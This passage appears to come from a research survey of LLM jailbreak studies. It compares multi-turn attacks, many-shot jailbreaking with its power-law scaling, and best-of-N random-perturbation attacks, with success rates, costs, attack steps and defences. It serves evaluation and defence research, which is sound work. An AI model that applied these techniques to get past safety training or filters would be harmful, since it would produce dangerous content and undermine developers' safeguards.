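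In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how much call budgets and judges affect multi-turn results. They first ran five published attacks on 159 HarmBench requests, using each attack's own judge and up to 50 calls in total. They then limited every attack to ten calls with no restarts, separately required three judges to agree on each success, and finally applied both changes together. The table gives the ASR on GPT-5 under each set of conditions, and on GPT-4o under the strictest set for comparison.

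| Attack | GPT-5: original settings | GPT-5: ten calls | GPT-5: three judges | GPT-5: both limits | GPT-4o: both limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% | 44.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% | 17.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% | 59.8% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% | 19.5% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% | 67.3% |

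Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door look strongest under their original settings, but most of their lead comes from lenient judges. The success rate of X-Teaming, which can restart with a new strategy, falls by nearly half when it is limited to ten calls. Crescendo looks weakest under the original settings but ranks second under equal conditions. *EvalSafetyGap (2026)*, a survey of safety evaluation, does not compare published multi-turn success rates because studies differ in their requests, turn limits, model versions, judges and stopping rules.

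All five attacks did worse on GPT-5 than on GPT-4o under the same limits. GPT-5 is more capable and also has stronger safeguards, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

### Cisco's comparison of 15 closed models

In *Proprietary Problems*, a study for Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need extra protection. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and about 466 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could rephrase after a refusal, adopt a persona or escalate gradually. They tested the models without the filters or system prompts that a finished product might add.

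Single-turn ASR ranged from 2.19% to 64.91%, and multi-turn ASR from 7.89% to 88.30%:

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
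| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

The other six were GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and four more Claude models, with multi-turn rates between 12% and 16%. Sampling error alone is about three percentage points either way at these rates, so their order means little.

A model's single-turn attack success rate did not reliably predict its multi-turn rate. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 had nearly equal single-turn rates, but GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate was more than twice that of Claude Opus 4.5. All three Amazon Nova models did comparatively better against multi-turn attacks. Nova 2 Lite had one of the higher single-turn rates but the lowest multi-turn rate.

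The difference between a model's two rates does not isolate the effect of extra turns, because the two tests used different prompts. Cisco's researchers chose many of the single prompts for their high success rates, and the Nova models may have been vulnerable to those techniques. Conley and Chang describe their design as comparative and do not claim it identifies causes.

The multi-turn rate is the share of individual attacks that succeeded, and a conversation contained nearly five attacks on average. The share of conversations with at least one success was probably higher. Because the multi-turn rate is closer to a per-attempt break rate than to the ASR that Hagendorff and colleagues report, the two studies' figures cannot be compared directly.

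### Capability or safeguards?

Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable targets were usually harder to jailbreak. With four early Llama models left out, a curve based only on the target's MMLU-Pro score explained 83% of the variation in the highest ASR reached against each target. This may be because more capable models are better at recognizing what a user is trying to do. But developers of the most capable models may also spend more on safeguards, which would produce the same pattern even if capability had no effect.

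The four excluded models support the second explanation. Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B share a base model and have nearly the same MMLU-Pro score (21% and 22%), but Meta gave Llama-2 much more safety training. The fitted lines imply that an equally capable attacker would have an ASR of about 2% against Llama-2-7B and 54% against Vicuna-7B. The 2% is approximate because the line fits Llama-2 poorly, but Llama-2 also withstood attackers far more capable than itself. Meta's later Llama models returned to the general trend, although they were more capable.

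More capable closed models are not consistently harder to jailbreak either. In Cisco's test, the small GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano had about half the multi-turn attack success rate of the flagship GPT-5.4. The rate for Claude Haiku 4.5, also a small model, was 13.53%, compared with 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro. In the study by Hagendorff and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024, resisted jailbreaks about as well as the newer reasoning model o4-mini. The UK AI Security Institute has also found little relationship between a model's capability and the robustness of its safeguards.

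Changes to a single model provide a more direct test. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut its multi-turn ASR by 45 percentage points. This fits either explanation, because reasoning makes a model more capable and also lets it consider whether a request is harmful. Hagendorff and colleagues changed only the safeguards, by appending a fixed safety instruction to every message the targets received. With the instruction, the average peak harm score was 2.6 on a subset of ten requests, compared with 4.0 on the full set without it. They did not measure how much the instruction reduced the targets' usefulness.

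Robustness can also fall from one version to the next, as a test of newer Claude models shows. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with open-weight attackers of 27 to 32 billion parameters. The test used 7,826 requests, and an attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judges from different developers agreed. TAP ran with a much smaller tree than in the original study (a depth of three and a width of four). The persuasion attack rewrote each request once, without feedback from the target.

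| Target | TAP | One-shot persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.52% | 3.00% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 5.02% | 0.42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.75% | 7.63% |

Both attacks succeeded most often against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models. Persuasion worked 18 times as often on it as on Fable 5. Part of the increase may come from the attacker model, because Franco used a newer one against Fable 5.1 than against the other two and did not rerun the earlier tests. But a stronger attacker cannot easily explain the whole pattern, since TAP's success rate on child-safety requests fell by nearly half between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

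Much of Fable 5's advantage under TAP came from declining to answer at all. Across both attacks, it returned a non-empty reply to 56% of the prompts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 76% for Fable 5.1. Among the TAP prompts that received an answer, the success rates were close, at 9.7% for Fable 5, 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. The large differences remained under persuasion.

The formula from Panfilov and colleagues is compatible with both explanations, because b varies from target to target. There is strong evidence that a better attacker raises the ASR on a given target, but much weaker evidence that a more capable target will be more robust, because differences in b can outweigh the effect of the capability gap. Developers rarely disclose their spending on safeguards, so nobody outside the companies can test directly how far b follows it. A measured ASR can become outdated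 as stronger open-weight attackers appear, even if the target model never changes, and releasing a more capable successor will not necessarily bring the rate back down.

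## Many-shot jailbreaking and the number of examples in the prompt

In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker sends one long prompt containing many shots (example exchanges) in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, followed by the real request. Unlike PAIR, TAP and the multi-turn attacks, it doesn't require a search for a wording or line of conversation that works on the target model. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, tested the attack on models from four developers and found that a simple formula can describe how it grew stronger with the number of shots.

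### In-context learning and long prompts

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, an ability called in-context learning. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, give the example of a prompt that lists English words with their French translations, which leads the model to translate the next English word into French. In-context learning usually improves with more examples. Many-shot jailbreaking exploits this by filling the prompt with examples of an assistant always answering harmful requests. Hundreds of these examples can override a model's refusal training, though a handful rarely does.

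A prompt with hundreds of examples needs a large context window, the amount of text a model can take as input. Anthropic's announcement of the study, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), puts the typical window at about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 and the largest windows at 1,000,000 tokens or more some 15 months later. The longest prompts that Anil and colleagues used for harmful requests held 205 examples in nearly 70,000 tokens, or about 340 tokens each. A 4,000-token window would have held about 12 of them. Even with 16 examples, the attack succeeded on fewer than 6% of requests in every category, so it would hardly have worked on the models of early 2023.

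The basic attack also required API access, because apps such as ChatGPT did not let users insert an invented dialogue history.

### Success rates by number of shots

Anil and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Claude 2.0, with three kinds of test. The first used harmful requests in four categories. The second used yes/no questions about malign personality traits such as psychopathy, and the third used harmless questions that a jailbroken model would answer with insults. The table gives the share of harmful requests that Claude 2.0 answered:

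| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

These percentages are all multiples of 1/256, which suggests 256 requests per category and a sampling error of up to six points either way. Claude 2.0 itself judged the responses, using a prompt to distinguish refusals from potentially harmful answers, and agreed with human labels about 98% of the time. It did not check whether the answers were accurate or useful. The rates were still rising at 205 shots, so the table does not show where they would level off.

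The other two tests gave higher rates. Claude 2.0 insulted users more than half the time after about 8 shots and more than 90% of the time after 256. On the psychopathy questions, all five models tested gave the harmful answers almost every time after about 128 shots: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the open-weight Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. However, answering "yes" to a question about personality is much less serious than giving instructions for a crime, and the results on the closed OpenAI models come only from these questions.

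A separate part of the team repeated the attack with different code on the 200 standard HarmBench requests. With 128 shots, it succeeded on 31% of them against Claude 2.0. PAIR, the most successful black-box attack that HarmBench's researchers had run on that model, reached 2%. The two figures come from different judges, but that does not explain the gap, because HarmBench's judge was usually the more lenient when the two disagreed. The example exchanges came from the same benchmark as the test requests, which may have helped the attack. Adding other published jailbreaks raised its success rate to about 40%.

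### The scaling law

To describe how the attack strengthens, Anil and colleagues measured the probability that the model assigns to a harmful reply. They report it as a negative log-probability (NLL), which is zero for a reply the model is certain to give and grows as the reply becomes less likely. On every task they tested, the average followed a power law:

−E[log P(harmful resp. | n-shot MSJ)] = Cn^(−α) + K

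Here n is the number of shots, MSJ stands for many-shot jailbreaking and E denotes an average over requests. C sets the height of the curve, α sets how quickly it falls as shots are added, and K is the floor that it approaches with unlimited shots. If K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives

log(NLL) = log C − α log n

which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The paper calls its height the intercept and α the slope.

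This law describes the average NLL, not the ASR. The NLL is the negative log-probability of one particular text, summed over its tokens, and a long reply can be worded in countless ways. The NLLs measured on the harmful requests were in the hundreds. An NLL of 400 corresponds to a probability of about 10^(−174), yet Claude 2.0 answered between 14% and 37% of these requests at 64 shots. The NLL translates almost directly into a chance of success only for one-word replies, as in the personality tests.

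Averaging also hides differences between requests. If a model complies with one request 90% of the time and with another 0.01% of the time, its average chance of complying is about 45%. Its average NLL is about 4.7, which corresponds to a chance of about 1%.

The NLL shows changes too small to see in sampled replies. Claude 2.0 answered none of the requests about illegal or regulated goods at any shot count up to 8, so its success rate could not show whether extra shots were having an effect. But measuring the NLL requires log probabilities, which many interfaces do not return. Without them, an outsider can still run the attack but cannot measure how the NLL changes as shots are added. Anil and colleagues left out Google's models for this reason.

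The formula also breaks down at zero shots, where it gives an infinite NLL. A variant in the paper's appendix avoids this:

nll(n) = C(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K

The curve stays nearly flat until n approaches n_c, then bends into the power law. It fitted the psychopathy results well even with few shots, although Anil and colleagues acknowledge that the extra parameter may explain some of the improvement.

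### A worked example

The constants in this example are invented. Suppose K = 0, α = 0.5 and C = 8, so the NLL is 8n^(−0.5). Suppose also that each request has only one possible harmful reply and that all requests are equally difficult, so the chance of compliance is e^(−NLL). The table compares this model with one where C = 16.

| Shots | NLL, C = 8 | Chance of compliance | NLL, C = 16 | Chance of compliance |
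|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% | 16 | 0.00001% |
| 16 | 2 | 14% | 4 | 2% |
| 64 | 1 | 37% | 2 | 14% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 61% | 1 | 37% |
| 1,024 | 0.25 | 78% | 0.5 | 61% |

An attacker needs 1,024 shots to reach the same 61% chance with the second model, compared with 256 for the first, even though the second looks about 3,000 times as safe at one shot. In general, multiplying C by m multiplies the number of shots needed by m^(1/α), which is a factor of four when m = 2 and α = 0.5.

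Lowering α has a much larger effect. With C = 8 and α = 0.25, the attacker would need 65,536 shots for a 61% chance of compliance. Raising K caps that chance however long the prompt is, and with K = 3 the cap would be 5%.

### Training against the attack

Anil and colleagues found that training mostly changed the intercept, C. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning made harmful replies less likely at zero shots, but each further shot helped the attacker about as much as before. They then trained models against the attack, using harmless replies to many-shot prompts of up to 10 shots, and tested the supervised fine-tuned models on prompts of up to 30 shots. The intercept rose again, but the slope hardly changed and they saw no significant change in K.

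In the worked example, this raises C from 8 to 16. That could be enough to limit the attack if the context window is short. With room for only 256 shots, the second model's chance of compliance would reach at most 37%. But context windows have kept growing, and other jailbreaks can lower the intercept again. If adding another jailbreak halved C from 8 to 4, the attacker would reach 61% with 64 shots.

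Ackerman and Panickssery got a different result on Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 examples, including many-shot attacks of 8 to 65 shots that ended in a proper refusal or a polite answer. They also tested input sanitization, in which the company hosting the model strips out the markers that separate a user's turn from the assistant's. Fine-tuning reduced the benefit of adding shots on all four of their test sets, and on three of them extra shots no longer helped the attacker. With 48 shots, the original model was highly vulnerable, while the fine-tuned model almost never complied. The fine-tuned model maintained its performance on harmless tasks and refused fewer harmless requests than before.

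The two findings may be compatible. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks about as long as those they tested, while Anil and colleagues tested attacks up to three times as long as any in their training data. A model can learn to resist attacks of the lengths it has seen and still be vulnerable to longer ones. On the test set where some slope remained, Ackerman and Panickssery project that jailbreaks would return at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. They thought a prompt that long would not fit because they took the model's context window to be 8,192 tokens, but other researchers have run Llama 3.1 models on prompts of 128,000 tokens.

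### Changing the prompt before the model reads it

A developer can also add text to whatever the user sends. Anil and colleagues tested two such additions on Claude 2.0, using 205-shot attacks that succeeded 61% of the time without a defence. Placing 20 examples of refusals before the attacker's prompt reduced the success rate only to 54%, while a short warning before and after the prompt reduced it to 2%.

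The paper says in one place that this test used deception requests and in another that it used a mixture of all four categories. The mixture is more likely, because the 61% success rate without a defense is close to the four-category average of 59% in the main results and well below the 73% for deception.

Anil and colleagues also obtained the 2% without searching for prompts that could get around the warning, whereas TAP searched for prompts with a filter in place. They did not measure how often the warning led the model to refuse harmless requests. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it had put some mitigations into use and was still studying how much prompt-based ones reduced the model's usefulness.

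Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, add a single example of a refused request after the attacker's text. They report that this substantially reduces the success of many-shot and similar attacks, including on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while preserving the models' general abilities. It is surprising that one refusal should work where 20 did little. Its position may matter, since the successful warning from 2024 also had a part after the attacker's text.

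### Harmless tasks and larger models

In-context learning on harmless tasks follows curves of the same shape as many-shot jailbreaking. Anil and colleagues tested the base model underlying Claude 2.0 on six sets of questions covering logic, trivia and common sense, and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the correct answer fell as a power law in the number of examples. They also analysed a simplified model in which one component averages the information from all the examples. As the number of examples, n, grows, the average stabilises and the gap between the expected success rate and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The derivation does not assume that the examples are harmful. If the attack and ordinary in-context learning share a mechanism, it will be hard to remove the attack without damaging the learning.

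Chen and colleagues argue that each harmful example in the prompt shifts the model's internal representation of the request much as one step of fine-tuning on that example would. In two small open models, the representation of a fixed harmful request moved steadily towards the region occupied by harmless requests as the number of examples rose from 1 to 16. The mathematical argument holds only approximately, so the comparison is better read as an analogy than as a proven equivalence. On this view, many-shot jailbreaking lets someone without access to the model's weights temporarily produce a change that someone with access could make permanent by fine-tuning.

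Larger models also tend to learn faster from examples, which made them more vulnerable. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had a higher α and needed fewer shots. In the worked example, raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 would cut the shots needed for a 61% chance from 256 to about 100. By contrast, more capable targets tend to resist attacker models better. But the models here came from one family and had all been through reinforcement learning, so size is a more likely cause of the differences between them. Size may not affect α on every task. On two harmless benchmarks, a formula in which size changes only the height of the curve, not α, fitted an older family of models well.

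### Does the attack still work alone?

Many-shot jailbreaking still worked on closed models in 2025, though on a minority of requests. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reports that the model acted on about 25% of requests for harmful advice after many-shot prompts. The test came from the original study, but the system card does not give the number of shots. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 3 had nearly identical rates, so more than a year of general progress in training had made little difference to this weakness. The rate describes the model's own behaviour, not the effect of the separate safeguards that Anthropic also relies on for the most dangerous uses.

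Reasoning models did better in a test by OpenAI. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that many-shot attacks on o1-preview and o1-mini succeeded less than 5% of the time on a set of misuse requests. The rate reached 25% on a reworded version of the requests, where letting the models reason for longer did not seem to help. Zaremba and colleagues examined the replies and concluded that many of the reworded requests were ambiguous, so answering them did not clearly break the rules.

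They also ran the attack on arithmetic problems, where there is no such ambiguity. The attacker's examples showed a wrong way of answering, such as always adding one to the correct result. Longer attacks succeeded more often, as they had on earlier models. At any given length, though, the success rate fell towards zero as the models used more computation for reasoning.

Evidence from open-weight models is mixed. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models on 50 requests that models had refused without an attack. The models mostly resisted until the prompt approached its maximum length of 128,000 tokens, unless it also included a malicious instruction. With that instruction, the success rate rose, fell and rose again as the prompt grew. The total length of the prompt mattered more than the number of examples or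 their content, which is hard to explain if the model is just learning a harmful pattern from the examples. But most of these comparisons included the malicious instruction, so they are weaker evidence about the attack on its own.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tested this attack on 400 HarmBench requests. The average harmfulness of replies from unmodified models, including Llama 3.1 8B, tended to rise as the number of shots increased from 0 to 256. The paper also warns of a problem specific to this attack, in which a confused model may repeat parts of the hundreds of harmful exchanges already in the prompt. A judge that checks only for harmful content would count this as a success, even though the attacker has learned nothing new.

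Developers have released several generations of closed models since Claude Opus 4, so the 25% success rate against it may not apply to the models of late 2026. That rate is also for this attack alone, and an attacker can combine it with repeated sampling.

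## Best-of-N sampling and the number of attempts

Best-of-N sampling sends a model many short, randomly altered versions of the same request and succeeds if any one of them works. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method and tested it with up to 10,000 attempts per request. Unlike PAIR and TAP, it uses no attacker model and doesn't use failed attempts to improve later ones, so its results show how much an attacker can gain from repetition alone.

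### The algorithm and how it was tested

For each harmful request, the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. A program makes random changes to the request but keeps it readable. For text, it changes individual characters, for example their order or capitalization.
2. The target model receives the altered request and generates a reply.
3. A judge decides whether the reply is harmful.
4. If it is, the algorithm stops. If not, it returns to the original request and makes new random changes, up to a limit of N attempts.

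The attempts do not depend on each other, so an attacker can run them all at once.

Hughes and colleagues tested 159 requests from HarmBench, with up to N = 10,000 attempts per request and a temperature of 1. GPT-4o judged the replies, and filters removed common false alarms, such as replies that only restated the request. The researchers then read every reply that GPT-4o had flagged. They counted a reply as a success if it gave information relevant to the harmful request, even if the information was incomplete. Hagendorff and colleagues used a stricter standard that required detailed, usable instructions, although Hughes and colleagues describe most of their successful replies as comprehensive.

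Human review is especially important for this attack because each attempt gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags one refusal in a thousand as harmful, it will make at least one such mistake in 63% of runs of 1,000 attempts, even if the model never complies. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) used two automated judges to score the same replies from small open-weight models. One flagged 4.4% of them and the other 0.3%. In a blind human audit, only 14% of the replies flagged by the first judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the second.

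False alarms can also make the attack look weaker than it is. A run stops at the first flagged reply, so if a human later rejects that reply, the attack is counted as a failure on that request even though it had attempts left. Hughes and colleagues think this explains why the success rates for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 stopped rising at high N.

To estimate success at smaller budgets, they used bootstrapping, reshuffling each request's recorded attempts 100 times and averaging the results. This probably overstates success at small N, because a run ends with its first success and shuffling moves that success forward, on average to about the middle of the run. The figures for the full budget are unaffected.

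### Results on the models of 2024

The table gives the ASR for text requests at three budgets, and what Hughes and colleagues calculate the smallest and largest would cost.

| Target model | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | Cost, N = 100 | Cost, N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 85% | 95% | $3 | $321 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% | $13 | $1,311 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% | $9 | $866 |
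| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% | $14 | $1,352 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% | $22 | $2,167 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% | $34 | $3,428 |

When Hughes and colleagues sent each request once without changes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of them and Gemini 1.5 Pro with none. They had turned off Gemini's optional safety filter because an attacker could do the same.

The costs include both the target model and the judge, and appear to cover all 159 requests. If so, each success against GPT-4o at N = 100 cost about 11 cents. Later successes cost much more, since raising the budget from 100 to 10,000 attempts costs a hundred times as much but less than doubles the success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 35 requests that Claude never answered account for up to 350,000 failed calls to the target model, all visible to the developer.

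The attack also worked on models with extra defences. It succeeded on 52% of requests to a version of Llama 3 8B trained with circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal activations when it starts to produce harmful text. The rate on Llama 3.1 8B without this defence was 94%. On Cygnet, a commercial model that combines circuit breaking with undisclosed safeguards, the success rate was 5% until the researchers wrote a system prompt tailored to the model, which raised it to 67%.

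For images, Hughes and colleagues wrote the request inside a picture and varied its appearance. With 7,200 attempts, this succeeded on 33% of requests against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 56% against GPT-4o, compared with 87% for text on GPT-4o. For audio, they altered recordings of people reading the requests aloud. The success rate was 71% on GPT-4o's voice interface and 59% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, where it was about 11 points higher than for text. A single kind of change to a recording raised success by at most about five points, so the audio attack depended on combining several changes and repeating them.

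All these models are now out of date. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, the researchers' online summary, reports that they told other AI developers about the weakness before publication through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

### Altered requests compared with simple repetition

At temperature 1, a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so some of the attack's success might come from repetition alone. To test this, Hughes and colleagues sent every request 500 times unchanged.

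With 500 altered versions of each request, the attack reached success rates of 66% on GPT-4o, 57% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 23% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Repeating the same request unchanged reached roughly 19%, 3% and 7%. These three figures are estimates from ratios in the paper's main text, which seems to have swapped the results for GPT-4o and Claude. The main text gives 56% for GPT-4o and 68% for Claude, while the paper's cost table gives 66.0% and 56.6%.

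The random changes to the request also contributed more to the attack's success than the randomness of the model's replies. At temperature 0, where a model nearly always picks its most likely next token, repeating an unaltered request barely raised the success rate on any model except Gemini 1.5 Pro, but altered requests still worked well. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the attack's success rate by only 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus, though by 27.7 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

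### A formula for the number of attempts

Hughes and colleagues found that a power law described their results well across models and types of input:

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b)

Here log is the natural logarithm. The left-hand side is zero when every request has been broken, and it grows as the ASR falls. For one attempt, the formula gives an ASR of e^(−a). The constant b sets how quickly the ASR rises with N, because each tenfold increase in N multiplies −log(ASR) by 10^(−b).

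To estimate the constants, they take logarithms again:

log(−log(ASR)) = log a − b log N

This is a straight line, which they fit by linear regression to the average of the bootstrapped curves. They leave out the first five points and use values of N spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that the many points at high N do not dominate the fit.

Two results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet are enough for a rough version of the calculation. Its ASR was 41% at N = 100 and 78% at N = 10,000, so −log(ASR) was 0.892 and 0.248. Then

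b = log(0.892 / 0.248) / log(10,000 / 100) ≈ 0.28

a = 0.892 × 100^b ≈ 3.2

For N = 1,000, these constants predict an ASR of 62%, close to the measured 62.7%. For N = 100,000, they predict 88%, but this is an extrapolation to ten times the largest number of attempts in the study. The tenfold increase would make the attack succeed on about 15 more of the 159 requests. On the same curve, an ASR of 95% would take roughly 3 million attempts per request.

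Hughes and colleagues describe b as similar for many models and a as varying widely. But the same two-point calculation gives slopes (b) from 0.25 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.47 for GPT-4o mini. With these slopes, a tenfold increase in attempts reduces −log(ASR) by 44% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and by 66% for GPT-4o mini.

A defence helps more against a persistent attacker if it changes the slope of the power law. This also applies to many-shot jailbreaking, although its power law describes the likelihood of a harmful reply rather than the ASR. In the comments on the online post *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, one of the researchers said that circuit breaking seems to change the slope somewhat against best-of-N.

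### Forecasting from smaller tests

If the power law holds, a developer can test a model with a modest number of attempts and estimate how often a more persistent attacker would succeed. Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the ASR at 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The predictions were off by 4.6 percentage points on average (4.4 for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for audio).

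Forecasts were accurate for models with low final success rates but consistently too low for those with high ones. This is partly because the bootstrapping treats a request that remains unbroken after 1,000 attempts as impossible to break. When Hughes and colleagues instead gave such requests a small chance of success, the error fell from 5.0 to 3.3 points for GPT-4o and from 3.3 to 0.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With images, however, the same change made forecasts 32 points too high for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 26 points too high for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The right correction depends on how hard the unbroken requests are to break, which a short test cannot measure.

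Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimated how the chance of success varies across requests. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the ASR at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 points across 12 combinations of attack, target model and judge. A simpler method, which treated each request's observed success rate as its true rate, had an average error of 12.04 points. Their method did less well on the text changes of Hughes and colleagues when the target was GPT-4.1 mini, with forecasts 3.2 and 6.1 points too low, depending on the judge.

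Biroli disputes that the exponent is fixed. In tests on two open-weight Qwen models, the share of requests still unbroken fell faster and faster as N grew. Power laws fitted to the first 100 attempts therefore predicted this share poorly at up to 10,000 attempts. Their typical error ranged from a factor of about 1.4 to 20, depending on the model and judge. Most of these experiments added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which requires access to the weights, but Biroli found the same general structure when changing characters in the prompt instead.

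Both lines of evidence suggest that a power law fitted to a short test tends to underestimate a persistent attacker's success rate. The 88% extrapolated for Claude 3.5 Sonnet may therefore be too low, but none of these studies tested a closed model beyond 10,000 attempts.

### Most successful prompts fail when reused

Hughes and colleagues sent each successful prompt to the same model another 100 times to test whether it worked reliably. The paper's introduction gives an average repeat success rate of about 20%, while the detailed results give 30% for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. For text, the rate was about 45% on the two Claude models, 24% on GPT-4o and 15% on the two Gemini models. At temperature 0, a prompt usually worked either almost every time or almost never.

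Hughes and colleagues conclude that the attack exploits randomness rather than discovering reliable harmful patterns. They found no clear link between the changes that worked and the content of the request. When given lists of successful and unsuccessful prompts, the models could not identify what distinguished the two.

Some altered versions do seem to work better than others, though. Biroli trained a simple linear predictor on a small model's internal activations, recorded before the model began to reply. On data not used for training, the predictor explained 69% of the variation in success between altered versions of the same request. Whether a promising version works on a given attempt then depends on chance. An attacker without the weights cannot read these activations and has to find the better versions by trial and error.

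The successful changes did not carry over well to other requests either. Hughes and colleagues applied 480 random combinations of audio changes to all their requests on two Gemini models, and no combination worked on more than 4% of them. Best-of-N therefore works on most requests, given enough attempts, but it does not give the attacker a reusable prompt. Each new request needs its own search, which produces more failed attempts.

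### Combining best-of-N with many-shot examples

An attacker can reduce the number of attempts by starting from a stronger prompt. Hughes and colleagues placed 100 example exchanges before each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and randomly altered both the examples and the request. The examples alone succeeded on 6.3% of requests, and best-of-N alone reached 74% after 6,000 attempts. Combining the two reached 74% after 218 attempts and 89% after 6,000. The paper's introduction gives 274 attempts instead of 218, but only 218 matches the 28-fold improvement it also reports.

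On the other models, the researchers used a variant of PAIR to find an opening text that worked on several requests at once, then ran best-of-N with that text in front of each request:

| Target model | ASR at N = 6,000, best-of-N alone | ASR at N = 6,000, combined | Attempts for the combined attack to match best-of-N alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (many-shot) | 74% | 89% | 218 |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 97% | 149 |
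| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 57% | 353 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 58% | 94% | 71 |

These savings in attempts do not account for the work of preparing the examples or opening texts, or for the far greater length of the many-shot prompts. If the examples were as long as those of Anil and colleagues, 100 of them would total about 34,000 tokens, and 218 such prompts would contain more text than 6,000 short requests. The combination makes an attacker much harder to spot by counting failures, but may not make the attack cheaper.

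### Later models

Reasoning models were also vulnerable. In a comment under the online summary, a researcher reported a success rate of 69.2% for o1-mini after 3,000 attempts, compared with nearly 90% for GPT-4o mini. In the abstract of the paper's 2025 conference version, Hughes and colleagues describe the attack as similarly effective on reasoning models like o1.

The clearest result for a closed model released in 2025 is for GPT-4.1 mini. Feng and colleagues used the same kind of text changes on 159 HarmBench requests, and the ASR after 1,000 attempts was 93% with one automated judge and 89% with another. The human-reviewed ASR for the older GPT-4o mini was 85% after the same number of attempts. These figures can't be compared closely because they were judged differently, but there is no sign that the newer model was more resistant.

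Most later work on best-of-N uses open-weight models. Biroli did not test the leading closed models because of the computing cost and the providers' terms of service. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the original text attack with 100 attempts per request and succeeded on 89% of requests against Llama 3.1 8B, 92% against Qwen2.5 7B and 62% against Gemma 2 9B. Instructing each model to assess the request before answering it reduced the rates to 3%, 0% and 0%.

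Training can also make the attack less effective. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 98% success rate against Llama-2-7B after 7,200 attempts. A new training method reduced that rate to 14%, and reduced the rate on Gemma 2 2B from 82% to 12%. PAIR and TAP had almost always failed against the unmodified Llama-2-7B, but they made only about 60 target calls per request, so some of the model's apparent strength may have come from the small number of attempts.

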